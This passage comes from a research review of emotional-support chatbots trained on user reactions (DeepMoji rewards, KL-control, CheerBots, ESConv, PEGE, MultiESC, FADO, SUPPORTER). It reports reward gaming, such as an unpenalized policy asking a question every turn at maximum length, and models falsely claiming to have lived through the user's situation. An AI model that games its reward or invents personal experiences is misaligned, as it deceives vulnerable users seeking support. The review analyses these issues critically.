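To score sentiment, they used DeepMoji, a model that had learned from Twitter to predict which of 64 emojis fits a text. They gave happier emojis higher weights and multiplied each weight by the emoji's predicted probability. The two sentiment terms have 28 percent of the total weight, but their influence is uncertain because the published equation doesn't show how the terms were scaled. For example, the question term can't exceed 1, while a user's answer can easily contain ten words.

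The models then had to learn from other models' recorded conversations, without trying out replies of their own. Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word. The estimates are unreliable for words that rarely appear in the recorded replies. A system that always picks the word with the highest estimate will tend to pick words whose value it has overestimated, and it can't correct these errors without new conversations.

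They addressed this by penalizing departures from the original language model, a method called KL-control. For each word, the system maximizes

reward / c + log p(word) − log π(word)

where p is the word's probability in the original model, π is its probability in the new policy, and c is 2. For example, if the policy raises a word's probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the penalty is log(0.40 / 0.10), or 1.39. The reward must be at least 2.77 to make up for it. The penalty has a purpose similar to that of the imitation loss in HappyBot, since both keep the language close to what people write.

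Without the penalty, the policy earned reward in the easiest ways. It asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum length of 30 words, producing text such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." With the penalty, the replies were mostly readable and became more polite, cheerful and supportive. When a user wrote "hey, what's up?", the reply included "i'm so happy that you're not alone." Jaques and colleagues noticed this shift in all the models that learned from users' reactions, and the one trained only to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful. They measured supportiveness by counting phrases such as "you'll be okay" and "you're right", so the measure doesn't show whether support was appropriate.

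To evaluate the models, 90 crowd workers talked to them for at least three turns and then rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The workers rated their own conversations, which is rare in this literature. Models with the penalty scored a total of 14.0 to 14.7 out of 35, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 for those without it.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate model on each reward. The model trained on users' sentiment had the highest total score, 15.40, followed by those trained on asking questions (14.71), words elicited (13.70) and sentiment transition (13.60). Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on each reply gave only 13.00, because people seldom voted. The order is uncertain, since the margins of error are about 1.5 points either way. The model trained on sentiment elicited more positive messages from new users, as intended,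 but the model trained to elicit longer messages was not the best at doing so.

However, when Jaques and colleagues compared the reinforcement-learning models with the original language model, they found that users wrote more positively to the new models but didn't rate the conversations higher. They conclude that their rewards don't fully capture what makes a conversation good. One might add that people tend to answer politeness with politeness, so a user who responds to a compliment with "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!" may feel much the same as before.

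### Using the reaction as an input

The same information can guide training without reinforcement learning. A model can learn to imitate each recorded reply while receiving the user's later reaction to it as an extra input. When the model is deployed, its developers set that input to the desired reaction. This approach can learn from every recorded exchange, whereas the earlier method kept only successful replies.

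*EmoElicitor* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to about 147,000 Twitter conversations. Each ended with a user message containing one of 58 emojis, which served as the label for the user's reaction. For each word of the reply before that message, the network computes a probability distribution over lists of 64 numbers and draws one list, which helps determine the word. During training, one part of the network computes this distribution from the earlier conversation, the reply and the words of the user's final message. A second part learns to produce a similar distribution from the earlier conversation, the emoji and the preceding words of the reply, because the loss penalizes the difference. When the system is in use, the user has not yet responded, so only the second part runs.

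Five graduate students rated replies to 200 posts. They judged that 55.7 percent of EmoElicitor's replies could elicit the requested emotion, compared with 43.2 percent for a similar model with a single list of numbers per reply and 38.2 percent for a pretrained language model that received only the emoji. EmoElicitor's replies were also more often on topic (71.6 percent, compared with 66.2 and 61.1 percent).

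An automatic test suggests weaker control. For each conversation in the test set, EmoElicitor generated 58 replies, one for each emoji. A classifier then predicted the ten most likely reactions to each reply, given the conversation. The requested emoji was among them 23.0 percent of the time. A system that ignored the request and generated the same reply 58 times would score 10/58, or 17.2 percent, so the request made only a small difference. The human judges' task was probably more forgiving because they saw requests in proportion to how often each emoji occurs, and a single emoji accounts for about 34 percent of the labels. Removing the user's next message from training lowered the automatic score only to 22.5 percent, so most of what the model learned about reactions seems to have come from the emoji.

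Jiang and colleagues replaced the emoji with a single number in the Emotion Eliciting Machine (EEM). They extracted 55.5 million triplets of message, reply and next message from Reddit, and their classifier (accuracy 0.71) scored the user's two messages as s₁ and s₂. From these they computed an "emotion eliciting factor":

λ = μ × s₂ + (1 − μ) × (s₂ − s₁ + 1) / 2

This λ combines the user's sentiment after the reply with the change in sentiment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A small network calculates μ, the balance between the two, separately for each exchange. This λ is unrelated to the weight in HappyBot's loss.

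When μ is 0.5, a user who goes from 0.15 to 0.60 has a rescaled change of (0.60 − 0.15 + 1) / 2 = 0.725, so λ = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.725, or about 0.66. A user who was already happy and goes from 0.80 to 0.85 has a rescaled change of only 0.525, but λ is about 0.69, higher than for the user whose mood improved much more. With μ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 0.75 × s₂ − 0.25 × s₁ + 0.25, which gives the final level three times the influence of the starting level. EEM is meant to improve the user's mood, but its label still favors conversations that were pleasant to begin with.

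The reply generator has a positive half and a negative half, each with its own way of attending to the message and its own decoder, the part that writes the words. At each step, EEM blends the two halves in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, so an exchange with a λ of 0.9 mostly trains the positive half. In use, Jiang and colleagues set λ to 1, so only the positive half contributes. Hardly any training examples have this setting, because λ reaches 1 only if a user's score goes from exactly 0 to exactly 1.

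Jiang and colleagues compared EEM with other models on 200 messages. Five annotators scored each reply from 0 to 2 for whether it was appropriate and whether it would elicit positive emotion. They also had a separate model generate the user's probable next message and scored its sentiment. The messages the systems replied to had an average sentiment of about 0.41.

| System | Training data | Next sentiment | Elicits positive emotion | Appropriate |
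|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder-decoder | All | 0.38 | 1.06 | 1.84 |
| Plain encoder-decoder | Positive exchanges | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.61 |
| Emo-HRED | All | 0.39 | 1.13 | 1.74 |
| Emo-HRED | Positive exchanges | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| EEM, λ from the level only | All | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| EEM, λ from the change only | All | 0.54 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| EEM, both | All | 0.57 | 1.62 | 1.84 |

Keeping only exchanges in which the user's sentiment rose and ended above 0.5 improved elicitation in the plain model but made its replies less appropriate. EEM improved elicitation more, without that loss. Part of the difference may be due to the amount of data, since only about 37 percent of the messages scored above 0.5. The table also has one of the few direct comparisons between training on the level of the user's sentiment and training on the change in it, in which the change did slightly better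 and the combination did best.

The next-sentiment column is weaker evidence than the annotators' scores, because the same classifier was used to produce λ for training and to score the results. If it overrates certain phrases, EEM would learn to elicit them, which would inflate its next-sentiment score. The annotators' scores don't depend on the classifier, although they come from people who weren't in the conversations.

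λ does give some control over the replies. When the message was "Can you help me?", a λ of 1 produced an offer of help and a λ of 0 produced "I don't know if you can help me." In between, the results were less orderly. At 0.8 the answer was "I love that game."

Using failures as well as successes does not solve the problem of common replies. In the earlier example, a model that perfectly imitates replies followed by a good reaction would still write "Cheer up!" three times out of four, because people write it so often. REINFORCE would favor "You did well to try", because its average reward is three times as high. This is an advantage of reinforcement learning, provided the reward is accurate for replies that people rarely write.

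### Letting a simulated speaker answer

HappyBot's predictor predicts only one message ahead. *CheerBots* (Jhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulates several turns, using a model of the speaker that writes complete messages. This model is a version of GPT, an early generative language model, trained on the speakers' messages in EmpatheticDialogues. It receives a description of the speaker's situation so that its messages stay on topic. Later systems simulate the speaker with a much larger language model.

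Each simulated turn has four steps:

1. A detector identifies the emotion in the speaker's message.
2. A predictor chooses an emotion for the reply.
3. A response model produces a reply with that emotion, either by selecting one from recorded conversations or by writing a new one.
4. The simulated speaker answers.

The detector also converts the speaker's emotion into a valence score. "Joyful" has a valence of 0.85 and "afraid" has −0.12. After three turns, the reward is

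R = (valence of the speaker's last message) − (valence of the speaker's first message)

If a speaker starts out afraid and ends up joyful, the system scores 0.85 − (−0.12) = 0.97. Only the first and last messages count, so a temporary drop in the speaker's mood doesn't lower the score. In principle, the system can ask what went wrong, let the speaker describe it, and still receive full credit if the conversation ends well. This answers the objection that scoring each exchange separately penalizes the system for asking questions.

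The score depends on models that make mistakes. The detector identified the correct emotion, out of about 30, 60 percent of the time. Published valence scores existed for only 19 emotions, so Jhan and colleagues used the detector to estimate the rest.

Reinforcement learning changes only the predictor that chooses the reply's emotion, while the detector, the response model and the simulated speaker stay fixed. The predictor chooses one of about 30 emotions per turn, rather than one of thousands of words at each step. This also keeps the language from degrading, because the predictor cannot earn reward by stringing happy words together. But it controls only a reply's emotional tone, so it cannot learn which question to ask or which of two caring replies is better.

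Before reinforcement learning, the simulated speaker's valence rose by an average of 0.13 over three turns. When the response model selected recorded replies, valence rose by 0.202 after training with a policy gradient (the family of methods that includes REINFORCE) and by 0.317 after deep Q-learning. When the model wrote its own replies, the gains were 0.222 and 0.157, respectively. Over a single turn, the untrained system had almost no effect (−0.002), and the best trained one raised valence by 0.11. Over three turns, the best system raised valence by about 0.19 more than the untrained one, roughly a fifth of the distance between "afraid" and "joyful". This gain was measured with the same simulated speaker and detector used in training.

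Before training, the predictor spread its choices fairly evenly across the emotions. After training, it earned its reward by favoring a few, such as joyful, proud and caring. Although the reward concerned the speaker's feelings, the system seems to have learned mainly to adopt a positive tone. When a user had gone into a job interview unprepared, an earlier retrieval system asked, "How did it go?" The trained system instead offered reassurance, suggesting that it might have gone better than the user thought, although nothing in the reward discouraged the question.

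For the human evaluation, Jhan and colleagues collected 249 questionnaires asking students at National Taiwan University which of two replies showed more empathy. The students preferred the Q-learning retrieval system to the same system before reinforcement learning by 52.7 to 28.3 percent, with the rest undecided. They also preferred it to the recorded human replies, by 48.1 to 33.2 percent. For the system that writes its own replies, they preferred the version with reinforcement learning to the one without it by 46.2 to 30.3 percent, but they preferred the recorded human replies to that system by 46.2 to 36.3 percent.

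In these comparisons, the students saw each reply together with a response from the speaker, which may explain part of the result. In the job interview example, the trained system's reassurance was followed by "Yeah, I think so. Thanks for the encouragement." The recorded human reply, which asked whether the user had got the job, was followed by the news that they hadn't. Someone judging how much empathy the speaker received could easily credit a reply for the thanks that followed it. A fairer test would hide the speaker's response or have several people respond to each reply.

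### Why retrieval accuracy fell

Reinforcement learning sharply lowered the accuracy of the retrieval version of CheerBots on a standard test, in which the system tries to pick the reply a person actually gave from 100 candidates. Accuracy fell from 65.1 percent to 24.8 percent with deep Q-learning and 21.1 percent with the policy gradient. Taken at face value, these results mean that the system's replies became less relevant as its mood score improved.

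Jhan and colleagues give a less worrying explanation. Their system considers only candidate replies with the emotion that the predictor has chosen. If the person's recorded reply was apprehensive and the predictor now chooses "joyful", the system excludes that reply before comparing candidates, however well it fits. Reinforcement learning did not change the part that matches replies to conversations, so it could not have affected that part's accuracy without the emotion filter, which was 62.2 percent.

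The human judgments support this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, relevance rose from 3.67 to 3.90 after Q-learning, slightly above the 3.81 for recorded human replies, and fluency rose from 3.74 to 3.97. Retrieval accuracy also failed to predict preferences in a comparison without reinforcement learning. Judges preferred an older retrieval system with 54.1 percent accuracy to the untrained system with the emotion filter, which had 65.1 percent accuracy, by 52.6 to 31.1 percent. They preferred the Q-learning system to both, although it had the lowest accuracy of the three.

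The fall therefore mostly reflects departure from the recorded reply, but some loss of relevance remains possible. The filter can also remove the best reply, leaving only replies that fit less well. This is more likely when there are few candidates. If 100 candidates are spread over about 30 emotions, only three or four are left after filtering, and perhaps none of them suits the conversation. Searching the whole collection gives far more candidates for each emotion and a better chance that one fits, so the test with 100 candidates exaggerates the loss of relevance. Measuring accuracy only in cases where the recorded reply passes the filter would show how much of the fall comes from excluding it, and rating the replies without the speaker's response would show whether relevance had suffered.

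## Emotional support over many turns, 2021 to 2022: when to comfort and when to encourage

CheerBots simulated several turns but controlled only the emotional tone of each reply. A supporter also has to decide when to keep discussing the problem and when to move on. From 2021, researchers built datasets and training methods to address that decision.

### Looking back and moving forward

*Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) studied how human counselors balance two aims, using conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free service where trained volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. A counselor has to show understanding of what the person has already said and also move the conversation toward a way of coping. A counselor who moves ahead too eagerly may rush the person before they feel understood, while one who only responds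 to what has been said may leave them going over the same troubles.

The researchers measured this balance without labeling messages by hand. For each phrase counselors use, they examined the messages people sent just before and just after it. A question about whether the person has confided in anyone tends to get answers about friends and relatives, but it can follow almost anything. "Sounds frustrating" follows descriptions of frustrating situations, but many kinds of answer can come after it. They turned each message into a list of numbers and measured how widely the messages on each side were spread around their center. Then they computed

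orientation = (spread of the preceding messages) − (spread of the answers)

If the spread is 0.8 before a phrase and 0.6 after it (invented numbers), its orientation is +0.2, which makes it forward-looking.

About two thirds of the phrases were backward-looking. Counselors' messages became more forward-looking as a conversation went on, as their training recommends. Conversations that people rated helpful were more backward-looking, on average, than those they rated unhelpful. But the longest and the shortest conversations both had weaker attempts to move forward, so looking back isn't enough by itself. People rated only 26 percent of the conversations, and 89 percent of those ratings were positive. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found the same pattern when they compared counselors instead of conversations, but they don't claim it is causal.

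If the pattern does reflect good counseling, the same standard can't apply to every reply, because dwelling on a bad feeling may be right in the second message but wrong in the twentieth.

### ESConv: support rated by the people who sought it

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined emotional support as a task that spans a whole conversation. A seeker arrives with a negative emotion and rates its intensity from 1 to 5. The supporter has to find out the emotion and its cause during the conversation, and succeeds if the intensity is lower at the end.

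Liu and colleagues divided the conversation into three stages, adapted from Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. The supporter helps the seeker identify the problem (exploration), comforts them (comforting), and then helps them decide what to do (action). Hill's middle stage is insight, where the helper offers new interpretations of the person's behavior and feelings. Liu and colleagues had in mind the support that friends and family give, not therapy, and thought insight too risky for people without experience, so they replaced it with comforting. Supporters can return to an earlier stage when the seeker needs it.

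Supporters work through the stages with eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's account more concisely | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Describes what the seeker feels | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to strengths and encourages | 16.1% |
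| Providing suggestions | Proposes ways to change the situation | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or anything else | 18.1% |

The researchers trained crowd workers as supporters. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 passed a tutorial with a quiz on each stage and strategy. Before a chat, the seeker named a problem and an emotion, rated the emotion's intensity and described the situation. In about three quarters of conversations, the situation was current. The supporter picked a strategy before writing each message. After every two messages from the supporter, the seeker rated how helpful those messages were, from one to five stars. At the end, the seeker rated the emotion's intensity again, along with the supporter's empathy and relevance. The resulting dataset, ESConv, has 1,053 conversations, which average 29.8 messages and 22.6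 minutes.

Average intensity was 4.04 before the conversations and 2.14 after. The average star rating rose from 4.03 in the first third of a conversation to 4.30 in the second and 4.44 in the last. Supporters asked most of their questions early and gave more suggestions later, while the share of comforting strategies stayed fairly constant. A reward based on the next star rating could therefore discourage questions, the problem Lubis had raised.

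The fall in intensity partly reflects how the researchers chose the conversations. They started with 2,472 and removed those the seeker hadn't finished or with fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. A program then approved 1,053 of these. It checked whether intensity had fallen by at least 1 point, whether the seeker had given ratings of at least 3 for empathy and 4 for relevance, and whether messages were long enough. According to the appendix, a supporter had to meet three of the four criteria that applied to them, although a note in the main text gives a different rule.

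A conversation could therefore pass without any fall in intensity, and 130 did. Liu and colleagues reviewed these conversations and concluded that most of the seekers had misread the scale and rated how good they felt instead of how bad. They changed the intensity in 92 percent of the 130, using the seekers' other answers as a guide. The correction is plausible, but it replaced the seeker's own rating with the researchers' judgment in about 120 conversations, some 11 percent of the dataset. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have happened without the supporter's help. The drop of 1.9 points describes conversations selected largely for having gone well, so it overstates what supporters usually achieve.

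ESConv is still unusual in this literature because its ratings come from people describing their own problems. It became a standard resource, with 330 citations by June 2025, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026). Some later datasets have no human seeker. In ServeForEmo, language models play both the seeker and the supporter in 3,700 conversations, according to *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025).

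### The first ESConv models

Liu and colleagues trained two existing dialogue models, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, on these conversations. They cut each conversation into pieces containing one supporter message and the four messages before it, so each training example covered only a small part of a long conversation.

The simplest version learned to imitate the supporter's message. Another version first predicted the supporter's strategy and then wrote a message to match:

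P(strategy, reply | context) = P(strategy | context) × P(reply | context, strategy)

Neither version had a reward based on the seeker's mood. The seekers' ratings weren't included in the loss, so a message rated one star counted as much as one rated five. This probably did little harm, since only 4 percent of the ratings were one or two stars and half were five. But the models could learn only what supporters usually do, not which choices helped most.

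Crowd workers tested the models by taking the seeker's role, chatting with two models and saying which they preferred. The table compares the BlenderBot version that predicts strategies with three alternatives. Each cell gives the percentage who preferred this version, followed by the percentage who preferred the alternative.

| Alternative | Exploring the problem | Comforting | Suggestions | Overall |
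|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot without ESConv | 65–25 | 75–20 | 72–21 | 73–20 |
| ESConv, no strategies | 50–34 | 54–34 | 47–39 | 51–34 |
| ESConv, random strategies | 54–37 | 47–39 | 48–27 | 56–36 |

Most of the gain came from training on ESConv. The last row isolates timing, because the alternative used the same mix of strategies but chose them without regard to the conversation. Workers preferred the well-timed model overall, but the difference in comforting was not statistically significant. With 100 conversations per comparison, modest effects would be easy to miss. The workers reported which model they liked better, but Liu and colleagues do not report emotional intensity before and after these chats, although the dataset was built around that measure.

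In one test conversation, a seeker whose friend drank too much wondered about cutting off contact for a while. After asking only two questions about the friend, the model answered, "I think it's a great idea! I would do it if I were you!" It then claimed to have been in the same situation, imitating the self-disclosure of human supporters, although such a claim is false when a program makes it. The seeker said they felt better.

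### Selecting conversations with a happy ending

ESConv is small because every conversation needed a trained supporter. Wang and colleagues instead searched for support that had already happened. They began with 1.2 billion Chinese conversations between two people on public social media and kept those in which the same person wrote the first and last messages. They also required a classifier to assign a probability above 0.5 to one emotion category (negative, neutral or positive) for the first message, and above 0.9 to positive emotion for the last. They removed topics that usually end in thanks, as well as conversations that contained offensive language or named people, institutions or addresses.

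The resulting dataset, PosEmoDial, contains 819,391 conversations, about 0.07 percent of the original collection. Only 27 percent of them begin with a negative message, while 49 percent begin with a neutral one and 24 percent with a positive one. They average about four messages, so many contain only one or two replies from the second speaker. Training teaches the model to imitate those replies and leaves out the happy final message, which serves only to select the conversation.

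Discarding the failures hides how often each reply fails, as it did in the earlier systems that learned from successful replies. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) analyze a second problem, one of cause and effect, in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*. A person's circumstances influence both how others talk to them and how the conversation ends. For example, someone with a mild problem invites cheerful replies and also cheers up easily. In an extreme case, counselors say "you're welcome" after people thank them, but saying it more often wouldn't make anyone more grateful.

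Suppose 500 people have mild problems and 500 have severe ones. Conversations about mild problems end happily 80 percent of the time, and those about severe problems 20 percent, whatever the supporter says. Supporters joke in half of the mild conversations and a tenth of the severe ones. Jokes then appear in 30 percent of all conversations (300 of 1,000) but in 42 percent of those that end happily (210 of 500). A model trained only on the conversations that end happily would learn to joke more often than the supporters did, although joking has no effect in this example.

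Zhang and colleagues could reduce this bias in their study of crisis counseling. They compared counselors on the same shift, because the service assigns people to counselors at random within a shift, and they measured each counselor's habits and results in separate sets of conversations. Neither method is available for PosEmoDial, because people on social media choose which posts to answer.

### A schedule from empathy to encouragement

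Wang and colleagues' model, PEGE, starts from PLATO-2, a dialogue model with 1.6 billion parameters. In addition to using selection, they added two terms to the imitation loss. Both terms use the VAD lexicon, which represents each word as a point with three coordinates (valence, arousal and dominance).

The first term depends on an emotional distance. At each step of writing a reply, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Averaging the words' coordinates with these probabilities as weights gives an expected emotion for the next word. The distance is the straight-line distance between this point and the average emotion of the words in the user's opening message:

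distance = ‖ average emotion of the opening message − expected emotion of the next word ‖

To use invented numbers, if the opening message averages (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) and the expected emotion is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), the distance is √(0.4² + 0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.46. Because the calculation uses probabilities instead of a finished reply, the distance changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the model can learn from it by ordinary training, without sampling and scoring replies as REINFORCE does.

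Whether training should shrink or increase the distance depends on how far the conversation has progressed. Wang and colleagues multiply it by a progress schedule,

schedule = cos(π × turns so far / 7)

where 7 is the largest number of turns in the context. While the schedule is positive, a large distance raises the loss, so the model learns to stay close to the user's opening mood. Once it is negative, a large distance lowers the loss, and the model learns to move away. The full term also includes p, the probability that the opening message was positive:

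distance loss = sum over words of [p + (1 − p) × schedule] × distance

For an opening message with p = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Turns so far | Schedule | Weight on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −0.80 |

The schedule changes sign halfway between turns 3 and 4. If the user starts out happy (p = 0.9), the weight only falls from 0.99 to 0.80, so the model matches the user's mood throughout. SUPPORTER (2023) also uses a schedule, but as part of a reward.

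The schedule is the same for every user, so someone who needs ten messages to explain what happened gets encouragement on the same turn as someone who needs two. The training data also rarely reaches the later part of the schedule. If a turn is one message, conversations of about four messages mostly train the model at turns 1 and 3, where the weight still favors staying close to the user's emotion.

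Another weakness of the distance loss is that it measures how far the mood moves but not whether it improves. From the opening mood of (0.2, 0.6, 0.3), raising valence from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a distance of 0.3, and so does raising arousal from 0.6 to 0.9 with valence unchanged. The first reply would sound more pleasant and the second more agitated, but late in a conversation the loss rewards them equally. In practice, a user who starts with very low valence has more room to move up than down, and imitating conversations that end happily also makes the replies more positive.

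The second term is meant to offset a side effect of the first, which keeps the reply emotionally close to the opening message. If that message is miserable, the first term encourages miserable words, which may hurt the user. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the model for keeping the expected emotion far from (0, 0, 0), in proportion to the probability that the opening message was negative. This favors higher arousal and dominance as much as higher valence. In an invented example, an angry word at (0.1, 0.95, 0.6) is 1.13 from zero, slightly farther than a calm, pleasant word at (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), at 1.10.

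The complete loss is

loss = imitation loss + 5 × distance loss − 2 × distance-from-zero term

With the numbers above, the distance loss adds 5 × 0.91 × 0.46, or about 2.1, for each word on the first turn. The imitation loss is about the same for a word with a probability of 0.12, so the emotional terms are large enough to affect training.

### How PEGE was tested

In the tests, the original PLATO-2 simulated the user. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 opening messages, about a third each negative, neutral and positive, and had every system talk with this user for 20 messages. Three crowd workers then judged 50 of each system's conversations by majority vote. A conversation counted as successful guidance if the user moved to a positive state or stayed in one.

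| System | Positive guidance | Empathy before guidance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-2 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.934 |
| PLATO-2 trained on PosEmoDial | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.916 |
| PEGE | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.946 |

PEGE succeeded in 35 of 50 conversations, compared with 23 for the model trained on the same data by imitation alone. If the conversations are independent, the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. PEGE was also no less coherent. But the "user" was the same model that PEGE was built from, so the judges rated whether its text became or stayed cheerful, not whether a person felt better. In a third of the conversations, that text was cheerful from the first message.

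Wang and colleagues also report that 81 percent of the successful conversations showed empathy before encouragement, and they take this as evidence for that order. The figure can't show that the order helps, because judges scored empathy only in successful conversations. If 81 percent of the failures also followed that order, it would make no difference.

An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, helps separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. It uses two automatic scores. The first takes the average word score in the simulated user's later messages, relative to the lexicon's average, and sums it over the three dimensions. The second measures how closely the system's early replies match the user's opening mood, with 0 as the best score.

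| Training conversations | Added terms | User's later words | Early closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | −0.011 | −0.191 |
| Random | Both | 0.072 | −0.139 |
| Happy endings | None | 0.090 | −0.185 |
| Happy endings | Distance only | 0.065 | −0.134 |
| Happy endings | Distance from zero only | 0.068 | −0.177 |
| Happy endings | Both | 0.160 | −0.126 |

Choosing conversations with happy endings raised the user's score by 0.101 without the added terms, and the added terms raised it by 0.083 without the chosen conversations. The two gains were similar, and combining the methods gave nearly their sum. Either term alone did slightly worse than plain imitation, which fits the idea that the distance loss needs something to keep the model away from gloomy words. These differences are small and come from 100 conversations, with no margins of error. Early closeness is weaker evidence because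 the distance loss trains the model for almost exactly that.

### Choosing a strategy by the rating it may lead to

PEGE follows a fixed schedule. MultiESC, which Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) present in *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, instead tries to predict where each choice will lead. It uses a later release of ESConv with 1,300 conversations. Before each reply, it gives every strategy a score:

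score = (fit with the conversation so far) + 0.7 × (predicted future rating)

The first part of the score depends on how likely a human supporter would be to use the strategy at this point. Cheng and colleagues write it as −log P(strategy), but the system picks the strategy with the highest score, so the minus sign would favor less likely strategies. They presumably mean log P.

For the second part, one component lists up to six likely ways for the supporter to continue after the candidate strategy, with their probabilities. Another predicts the star rating the seeker would give after each sequence. The predicted future rating is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by its probability. The published system considers only the candidate strategy and the one after it, since looking further ahead didn't improve the results.

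Suppose a question has a probability of 0.30 and a predicted rating of 4.2, and a suggestion has a probability of 0.40 and a predicted rating of 3.6. The question scores log 0.30 + 0.7 × 4.2 = 1.74, and the suggestion scores log 0.40 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 1.60. The system asks the question, although a human supporter would be more likely to make the suggestion. At a weight of 0.7, one more predicted star offsets halving a strategy's probability.

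Predicted feelings affect only which strategy the system picks. The part that writes the reply still learns by imitation. The rating predictor's input includes the planned strategies and a summary of the conversation so far, but not the reply's wording, so a thoughtful reassurance and an empty one get the same prediction.

ESConv has very few one-star ratings, so Cheng and colleagues trained the predictor with 5,000 additional random strategy sequences, all labeled one star. The predictor may therefore have learned partly to recognize sequences that human supporters don't use. They also chose the weight of 0.7 because it gave the best agreement with human supporters' strategies, not because seekers felt better.

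This could explain why the system chose the human supporter's recorded strategy more often with lookahead (42.0 percent of the time) than without it (38.8 percent). The predicted rating for its choices also rose from 3.36 to 3.85, but some increase was almost guaranteed because the system chooses strategies using the same kind of model that predicts the rating.

The interactive test is more informative. Four graduate students studied the situations of seekers in 128 ESConv conversations, played those seekers in chats with pairs of systems, and chose the better system in each pair.

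| MultiESC compared with | Empathy | Exploring the problem | Suggestions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same system without lookahead | 36–39 | 47–29 | 45–31 | 46–32 |
| BlenderBot with ESConv strategies | 45–44 | 48–33 | 61–23 | 59–31 |

Lookahead helped the system explore problems and make suggestions, but not show empathy. For example, one user wrote that friends kept making jokes about the user's face. Without lookahead, the system sympathized and made up a story about having dealt with bullies itself. With lookahead, it asked, "Have you tried talking to them about it?" This moves the conversation on, but it is as much a suggestion as a question, whereas the human supporter had offered reassurance. Lookahead's overall advantage was significant only at the 10 percent level. The students were also acting, so they could judge the quality of the support but not whether it relieved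 real distress.

### Learning from strategies that failed

MultiESC uses seekers' ratings when it chooses a strategy. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *FADO*, put them into the training loss. For each strategy a supporter used in ESConv, they compute

feedback = (change in emotion) + (change in star rating) + 0.5 × (ratings of the whole conversation)

A classifier scores the emotion part of the feedback, and the other two parts come from the seeker. If the total is positive, the loss is the usual −log P(strategy). Otherwise it is −log(1 − P(strategy)), which trains the model to make the strategy less likely in similar situations. For example, when the model gives a strategy a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 after good feedback and 0.92 after bad feedback. Unlike the first ESConv models, this one can learn to avoid something a supporter did.

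It is unclear how often the feedback marks a strategy as a failure. The ratings of the whole conversation include empathy and relevance, which are usually 4 or 5 each, and the change in stress. Peng and colleagues define this change as the level after the conversation minus the level before it, so a seeker's relief lowers the feedback unless they reverse the sign somewhere. If they add these numbers unadjusted, a typical conversation with 4 for empathy, 4 for relevance and a 2-point fall in stress contributes 0.5 × (4 + 4 − 2) = 3. A strategy followed by a drop from five stars to three would then still count as a success unless the classifier's score also fell by its maximum of 1.

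Removing all feedback reduced FADO's agreement with the recorded strategies from 32.9 to 31.2 percent. This measure counts every departure from the supporters' choices as an error, which makes it an odd test of a method designed to depart from the less successful ones. Human judges preferred FADO's replies to those of three other systems, but they didn't compare versions with and without feedback, so the preference may come from other parts of the design, such as giving the model a written description of each strategy.

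## SUPPORTER (2023): how its mood and coherence rewards are computed

MultiESC chose between strategies by predicting the seeker's rating. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, objected that such models still learn mainly to match recorded replies and strategies, with no explicit goal of improving the seeker's mood. Their model, SUPPORTER, generates a reply during training and scores it with four rewards, two for mood and two for coherence. They trained it on about 840 of ESConv's 1,053 conversations.

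SUPPORTER rewards mood and coherence separately because the two goals can conflict. For example, encouragement can clash with what the seeker has just written. Zhou and colleagues warn that saying "Come on!" to someone who is still upset may cause resentment and make the person less willing to say how they feel.

### The encoder and its experts

SUPPORTER is built on the smallest version of BlenderBot, which has 90 million parameters. Liu and colleagues had used the same version for ESConv because the larger versions accept only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier conversation, which made the larger versions' replies less coherent.

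BlenderBot's encoder turns each token of the conversation into a list of numbers and produces one more list that summarizes the whole conversation. Zhou and colleagues added eight small networks, called experts, two for each of four prediction tasks. Each expert transforms the encoder's output to help with its task. In each pair, one expert is for positive words and the other is for negative words.

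| Task | What the two experts learn to predict |
|---|---|
| Current emotion | Emotions behind the seeker's latest message |
| Next emotion | Emotions behind the seeker's next message |
| Reply keywords | Keywords in the supporter's recorded reply |
| Next keywords | Keywords in the seeker's next message |

The emotion labels come from COMET, a model that makes commonsense inferences about described events. For each message, COMET listed ten words for how the writer might feel. Zhou and colleagues used the VAD lexicon to sort these words into positive and negative, and kept the frequent ones. A message can have both positive and negative labels. For example, someone who has just quit a job they hated may feel relieved and afraid. Each expert's loss is the average of −log P over its labels.

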